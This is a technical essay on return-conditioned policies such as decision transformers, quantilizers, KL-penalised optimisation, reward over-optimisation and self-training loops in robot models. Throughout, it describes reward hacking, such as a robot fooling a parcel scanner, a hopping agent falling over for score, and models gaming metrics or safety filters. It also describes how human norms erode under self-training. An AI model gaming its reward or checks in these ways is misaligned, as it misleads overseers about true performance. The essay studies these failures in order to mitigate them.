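Suppose 995 of the 1,000 episodes in a log have correct scores between 0 and 10. Twenty scored 10, thirty scored 9 and the rest scored lower. In the other five, the robot triggered a scoring error, for example by waving one parcel in front of the scanner, and each episode scored 100 despite having no true value.

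A request for 10 selects the 20 good episodes, and a request for 100 selects only the glitches. A request for 50 matches no episode, so the network has to extrapolate, as it does with targets beyond the data.

Now suppose the glitches produce a 10 instead. There are 25 episodes with that label, and the contaminated share is

$$\frac{\text{glitches}}{\text{glitches} + \text{genuine}} = \frac{5}{5+20} = 20\%$$

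The average true value is 8, so the user would do better to ask for 9. If only five episodes had really earned 10, half of the group would be glitches. The same number of glitches lowers the average true value more at scores that are hard to earn without a glitch.

An engineer who plotted the labels would see five episodes at 100 and none between 10 and 100. Glitches at 10 are much harder to find. Capping every score at 10, a common way to handle extreme rewards, would turn the first log into the second. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can also remove real information. For example, capping a stock-trading program's rewards would remove its incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

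### Fixed, percentile and exponential targets

Instead of using a fixed target, a program can draw the target from a high percentile of past returns, such as the top 5%. It can also choose episodes with probability proportional to $\exp(S/\beta)$, where a smaller $\beta$ favours high scores more strongly. With the glitches at 100, an ideal model would give these results:

| Request | Share of glitches | Average score | Average true value |
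|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Top 5% of returns | 10% | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| Top 1% of returns | 50% | 55 | 5 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 10$ | over 97% | over 97 | under 0.3 |

Increasing $\beta$ to 50 would cut the share of glitches to about 3%. But an episode that earned 10 would then get only 22% more weight than one that earned 0, so the request would hardly favour good episodes.

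The fixed target does best here because the user happened to pick a number below the glitches' scores. In a log where the glitches score 10, a target of 10 selects 20% glitches, and targeting the top 5% still selects 10% glitches. The exponential version never selects more than 20% glitches in that log, because a glitch gets no more weight than a genuine score of 10.

The percentile version is closely related to the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to a system that maximises its score. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as what people usually do, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm from sampling the top 10% is therefore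 at most ten times the expected harm from sampling the whole distribution.

The glitch log reaches this limit exactly. Five glitches add 500 points across 1,000 episodes, so its scores are too high by 0.5 on average. In the top 5%, the average overstatement can therefore be at most 0.5/0.05 = 10, and the actual overstatement is 18.5 − 8.5 = 10.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee depends on a limit to how far the score can understate true value. Suppose five of the episodes that scored 0 were really worth 100. The errors in the log would then average zero, and a naive calculation would predict no overstatement in the top 5%, even though the five glitches would still be there.

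Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring by imitating the best-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a simulated hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to lean and fall over. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the true measure than agents trained to maximise the score. Imitating the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat imitating all of them in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied.

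A decision transformer needs few changes to act as a quantilizer, because its training data already have return labels. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this may not be very useful, since any extra ability comes from choosing outputs that are rarer in the trusted distribution, where the guarantee is weaker. A commenter replied that the fair comparison is with systems that maximise a score directly.

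The guarantee also weakens if the program selects again at every step. Choosing from the top 10% at each of three steps can make a sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely as it was in the log.

### Exponential weighting as penalised reward maximisation

Developers often fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty uses KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes its own outputs:

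$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

Let $\pi_0$ be the recorded behaviour, $\tau$ an episode and $R(\tau)$ its measured return. The exponential version from the previous table is

$$\pi_{\exp}(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To compare any other policy $\pi$ with it, substitute this formula into the definition of KL and multiply by $\beta$:

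$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\exp}) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] + \beta \log Z$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\exp})$$

The left side is the penalised reward. On the right, $\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the last KL is zero when $\pi = \pi_{\exp}$ and positive otherwise. The exponentially weighted policy $\pi_{\exp}$ therefore maximises the penalised reward, which is $\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathrm{KL}$ when $\beta = 1$.

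*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the result as updating the original model on evidence that its output should score well. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole episodes.

A decision transformer can reach this policy without maximising reward in training if the program draws the target return with probability proportional to $P(R)\,e^{R/\beta}$. The multi-game model of Lee and colleagues uses this rule, with $\beta$ equal to 12 points of return. It beat plain imitation in 31 of 41 games, where the score was the real objective. The program draws a new return at every step, so the match with the penalised reward is only approximate.

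The proof also assumes that the policy controls the whole episode. This is true of text, where the model writes every word. If chance affects the result, the formula also makes lucky episodes more likely, which a robot can't do by choosing its actions.

### When conditioning is milder than optimisation

Conditioning on a moderate fixed target is milder than maximising the score because it gives no preference to scores above the target. A percentile request includes those higher scores but treats every episode above the cut-off alike. Requesting the top fraction $q$ of episodes gives a KL from the logged data of $\log(1/q)$, or about 4.6 for the top 1%. By the proof above, a percentile request raises the expected score no more than exponential weighting with the same KL.

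The difference disappears at extreme settings. In the first glitch log, conditioning on a target of 100, keeping the top 0.5% of returns, and weighting exponentially with a very small $\beta$ all select the same five episodes.

With independent normal errors, the exponential version gives the same trade-off as a typed target. It raises the average true value by $\operatorname{Var}(X)/\beta$ and the average score by $(\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(E))/\beta$, so the increase in true value is again $k$ times the increase in score.

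With heavy tails, a small KL no longer limits how high the average score can go. Suppose the measured return exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. Returns above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion episodes. A policy that raises their frequency to one in 1,000 gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL of only about 0.02. Raising the frequency of returns above a million to one in 100,000 gains as much, with a KL of about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that such gains are possible at a small KL for any heavy-tailed return. If the heavy tail comes from errors and the true value has a light tail, the gain is almost entirely error.

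Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi penalty, a related measure that limits the influence of extreme scores. Under the paper's assumptions about the tails, a fixed limit on that measure also bounds the gain in score.

### Over-optimisation in language models

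Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a system is optimized more strongly for an imperfect score. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement to supply the "true" scores, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then used the smaller models to optimize a language model's answers, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest.

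The true score rose and then fell with both methods. For best-of-$n$ it followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The fitted curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. Independent normal error cannot produce a peak, because its formula is a straight line. Gao and colleagues mainly blame unfamiliar answers, on which the smaller reward models were less reliable. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true value were not independent.

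One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a true score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and its true score was −0.34, although the smaller model scored it higher than the sponge. Results from single questions are noisy, and the best of 30,000, about a pothole, had a true score of 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge to the pothole, so the large reward model that gave the true scores was evidently flawed too.

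In these experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given KL. It had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same point about penalties in practice. So the equivalence with conditioning identifies the best policy for a penalised score, but it doesn't show that the score is accurate.

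Optimizing a flawed measure doesn't always make the true score peak and then fall. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found one case where the true score barely fell as KL grew, as expected under independent noise, and others that didn't match that expectation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true score may rise throughout, fall throughout, or change direction once as $n$ increases in best-of-$n$.

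A measure can also improve greatly without any progress toward the true goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 experiment by Wahi that scored how well a model's explanations matched reference explanations. Rewriting the prompt raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the wording of the references and identified defects no more precisely than before.

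Adding a second measure can introduce another set of errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard answers with poor safety scores and then pick the remaining answer with the highest reward. If a few unsafe answers pass the safety check by mistake and have high rewards, the second step will tend to pick them. A decision transformer with separate return and cost targets could fail in the same way.

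Gao and colleagues suggest testing decision transformers directly by asking for each score in turn and measuring the true score that results. With independent normal errors and a model that tracks its target, plotting true score against requested score would give a straight line with slope $k$. In the first glitch log, the line would rise to 10 and then drop to zero at 100.

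## When the model's own episodes become training data

With a fixed log, every return target selects among episodes already recorded. A model that trains on its own new episodes can discover behaviour missing from the log, but the episodes that carry each label then start to change.

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, built a loop of this kind. They first train a decision transformer on recordings and fill a buffer with the highest-return episodes. Each round then goes as follows:

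1. The model runs one complete episode with a target of twice the expert return.
2. The program adds this episode to the buffer and removes the oldest one.
3. It labels each step with the return-to-go that the episode really earned.
4. The network trains on samples from the buffer, and the next round begins.

The third step is hindsight relabeling, which replaces an episode's target return with the return it actually earned. On Hopper the target was 7,200, which no robot could earn. If an episode earned 2,000 and kept the label 7,200, the network would learn to associate 7,200 with behavior that earns 2,000. Without relabeling, Hopper's return soon levelled off well below what the full method reached.

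The original decision transformer always produces the same action from the same input, so it explores poorly. The online version predicts a range of actions and samples from it, and a training constraint keeps the average randomness above a minimum. When Zheng and colleagues removed the randomness from a small network, its performance began to fall after about 600,000 steps.

These are some of the scores after 200,000 steps of practice, where 100 is expert performance. IQL is a value-based method trained with the same recordings and practice.

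| Task and recordings | Online DT before | Online DT after | IQL before | IQL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.0 | 97.5 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| Walker, medium | 72.2 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.7 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Small maze | 53.1 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 89.5 |

Over eight walking-robot data sets, the online decision transformer gained 49.7 points in total and IQL gained 5.6, though their final totals were close (605 and 598). More than half of the 49.7 points came from one Hopper data set. The online decision transformer did not improve on HalfCheetah, where an ordinary reinforcement learning method trained from scratch reached 55.7 with the same amount of practice. Part of the reason may be that HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so 200,000 steps of practice replaced only a fifth of the 1,000-episode buffer.

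### What stays fixed and what moves

The reward function still computes every label, so a label of 3 parcels means three parcels in every round. The behaviour policy in Bayes' rule does change. Once the model's own episodes have filled the buffer, the ideal next model is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s,g) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s,g_{\text{asked}})\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here $g_{\text{asked}}$ is the target used for practice. The new model's behaviour at every target $g$ comes from the old model's behaviour at that one target.

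Suppose the parcel-trained delivery robot practises with a target of 4. It always takes the short corridor, and half of its trips deliver four parcels with two bumps, while the other half deliver three with one bump. Once these trips have replaced the original five trips in the buffer, a target of 3 always selects the short corridor, though it used to select the careful long-corridor trip half the time. A target of 2, which the user once typed to get a careful trip, no longer matches any episode.

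Zheng and colleagues saw a similar narrowing on Hopper. Before practice, the achieved return rose with the target until the target reached about 0.85 on their scale. After practice, it stopped rising at a target of about 0.1, so nearly every target produced the same high return. They suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy. Practice made the robot better at hopping but removed most of the user's control over the return.

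### Whether repeated training converges

Zheng and colleagues left open whether their loop always converges. A year later, *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found no decision transformer trained only on its own episodes, and suggested that the shifting data would harm training too much without recorded episodes to start from.

Upside-down reinforcement learning has the same loop, and it can diverge when actions have random outcomes. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with two places and two actions. Each action leads to its own place with probability 0.6 and to the other with probability 0.4. Each place is the goal half the time. The best policy always picks the action more likely to reach the goal, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

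Now train a new model on that policy's episodes. Each action makes up half of the data, because the two requests are equally common. Among the episodes that ended in the first place, 60% began with the matching action, so the new model picks that action only 60% of the time. Its success rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

Training has made a perfect policy worse. More rounds don't help, since each action still makes up half of the data.

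Repeated success conditioning converges in many random environments, as the 2026 proof showed, because the request is the same every time. If users only asked for the first place, the odds of the matching action would grow by half in each round. The online decision transformer's fixed target resembles this, but a return can include luck. In the log of gambles and sure payments, a model that practises with a target of 10 always gambles. After enough rounds, the buffer no longer contains the safe action, and the model can no longer select it when given a target of 5.

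The theoretical guarantees are much stronger in deterministic environments, where Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that the loop reaches an optimal policy. Their guarantee for nearly deterministic environments holds after any fixed number of rounds. They extend it to unlimited rounds in two special cases, one where the starting situations cover all the states that matter and one where only one policy is optimal. They also prove the unlimited-round guarantee in general for a version of the loop that mixes some uniformly random choice into each new policy. They consider this version a close relative of the online decision transformer. In some environments with more randomness, a tiny change in the probabilities can make the loop's success rate change abruptly.

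These proofs assume unlimited data, a finite environment and no network error. They also assume a fixed mix of requests, so they don't cover a percentile target whose level rises with the data. "Optimal" here means most likely to fulfill the request, so a policy can be optimal while exploiting a scanner that counts parcels twice.

### How human norms get diluted

Training on the model's own episodes weakens the protection that careful human recordings give. If the robot breaks a vase during practice and earns a high return, the episode joins the training data, and a high return target may later lead the robot to break a vase again.

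Some people who see imitation as a safeguard have proposed remedies: keep a fixed share of human episodes in the data, slow the change down, or have people judge the new behaviour as it appears. A fixed share protects less than it seems to, because a target selects only the episodes with its own label. Let $h$ be the human share of all the data. The human share behind label $g$ is then

$$\frac{h\,P_{\text{human}}(g)}{h\,P_{\text{human}}(g) + (1-h)\,P_{\text{model}}(g)}$$

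Suppose half of the training episodes come from humans and half from the model, and 1% of the human episodes but 50% of the model's earned the requested return. Then only about 2% of the episodes labeled with that return are human.

A percentile target adds another problem, because "the top 5%" refers to a higher return as the data improve. Take the earlier log of 1,000 episodes, where five glitches scored 100 and the best honest episodes scored 10. Suppose an ideal model requests the top 5%, can repeat the glitch at will, and in each round supplies all the data that isn't human. If $x_n$ is the share of glitches in its behaviour in round $n$, then

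$$x_{n+1} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{0.005\,h + (1-h)\,x_n}{0.05}\right)$$

| Human share of the data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 29% | 67% | 100% |
| 97% | 10% | 16% | 19% | 21% |

Selecting the top 5% multiplies the share of glitches by 20, so human episodes have to make up more than 95% of the training data to stop that share from growing. A fixed target of 10 selects no glitches in any round, which is a reason to prefer it to a percentile target.

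The 90% row also shows why slower change could help. People would have a few rounds to notice the glitch and relabel it, if someone were checking the scanner.

Zheng and colleagues tried percentile targets, which earned lower returns than a fixed target, but they measured only return. Their buffer discards the oldest recordings. They did not test keeping a fixed share of human recordings or check whether careful habits survived. Proposed tests would use small grid worlds with an obvious side effect or scoring bug, and record how suddenly the bad behaviour spreads.

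### RECAP and the "positive" label

A robot system from November 2025 uses relatives of all three remedies, though its designers wanted better performance rather than the preservation of norms. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their method is called RECAP. Physical Intelligence, the company behind it, explains that a robot which merely copied its past behaviour would keep making the same mistakes. RECAP therefore labels stretches of action by whether they improved matters:

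1. The robot attempts a task, such as folding a shirt. A human operator may take over to correct it.
2. People judge whether the attempt succeeded. Each step costs 1, and a failure costs a large extra amount.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining return from the images and the instruction.
4. A program computes each action's advantage, meaning how much better things went than the value function predicted.
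5. If the advantage is above a threshold, the program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the robot model's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model then trains on all the data, good and bad.

For example, suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is $-50 - 330 + 400 = 20$, so the robot has saved 20 steps.

At runtime the input always says "positive". Engineers can strengthen the request by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the label:

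$$\hat{\pi}(a) \propto \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{positive})}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}$$

If an action has probability 20% without the label and 40% with it, $\beta = 1$ gives 40% and $\beta = 2$ gives 64%. High values of $\beta$ can make the movements too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues rely mainly on the threshold.

That threshold is usually reset in each round so that about 40% of the new attempts' actions count as positive, and the value function is retrained too. A fold that counted as positive in the first round may therefore count as negative in the second. Like Quark's top token, "positive" stands for a rank within data that keeps changing.

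Human judgement enters when people decide what counts as success, and again when the program marks every human correction as positive without using the value function. Marking them all as positive assumes the corrections are good, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality.

Practice on the robot more than doubled successful tasks per hour for varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates passed 90% on every task except varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test, people counted a shirt as a success only if the collar faced up, and the robot reached a 97% success rate after two rounds. This is good evidence that the people who define success can redirect the behaviour with fairly little data.

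RECAP keeps the demonstrations as new attempts accumulate, but does not hold their share of the training data constant. It also restarts each round of training from the original pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found useful for limiting drift, although they report no measurements comparing training with and without the restart. They also did not test whether unlabelled norms survive repeated rounds of training.

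There is little outside evidence. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares its own method with a reproduction of RECAP's labelling on a fixed amount of data, without the practice loop, and concludes that neither method is consistently better.

### Quality, speed and mistakes as separate labels

The company's next model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), replaced the single label with several. Each training episode has a label for its length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps, and a human quality score from 1 to 5. People also mark the stretches that contain a mistake. At runtime, the prompt specifies fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

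An episode length of 2,000 steps means the same thing in every generation of data, unlike the label "positive". A quality score of 5 keeps its meaning only as long as the raters keep the same standard. The labels also give the user back some choice, since the user can prompt for a slower pace.

The training data include failures and episodes from earlier models, some of them trained by reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that one model trained on such data matched the separate RECAP-trained specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes. Episodes from one model therefore now help train the next, and a habit that the specialists picked up during practice can reach their successor under a label of 5 if the raters did not object to it.
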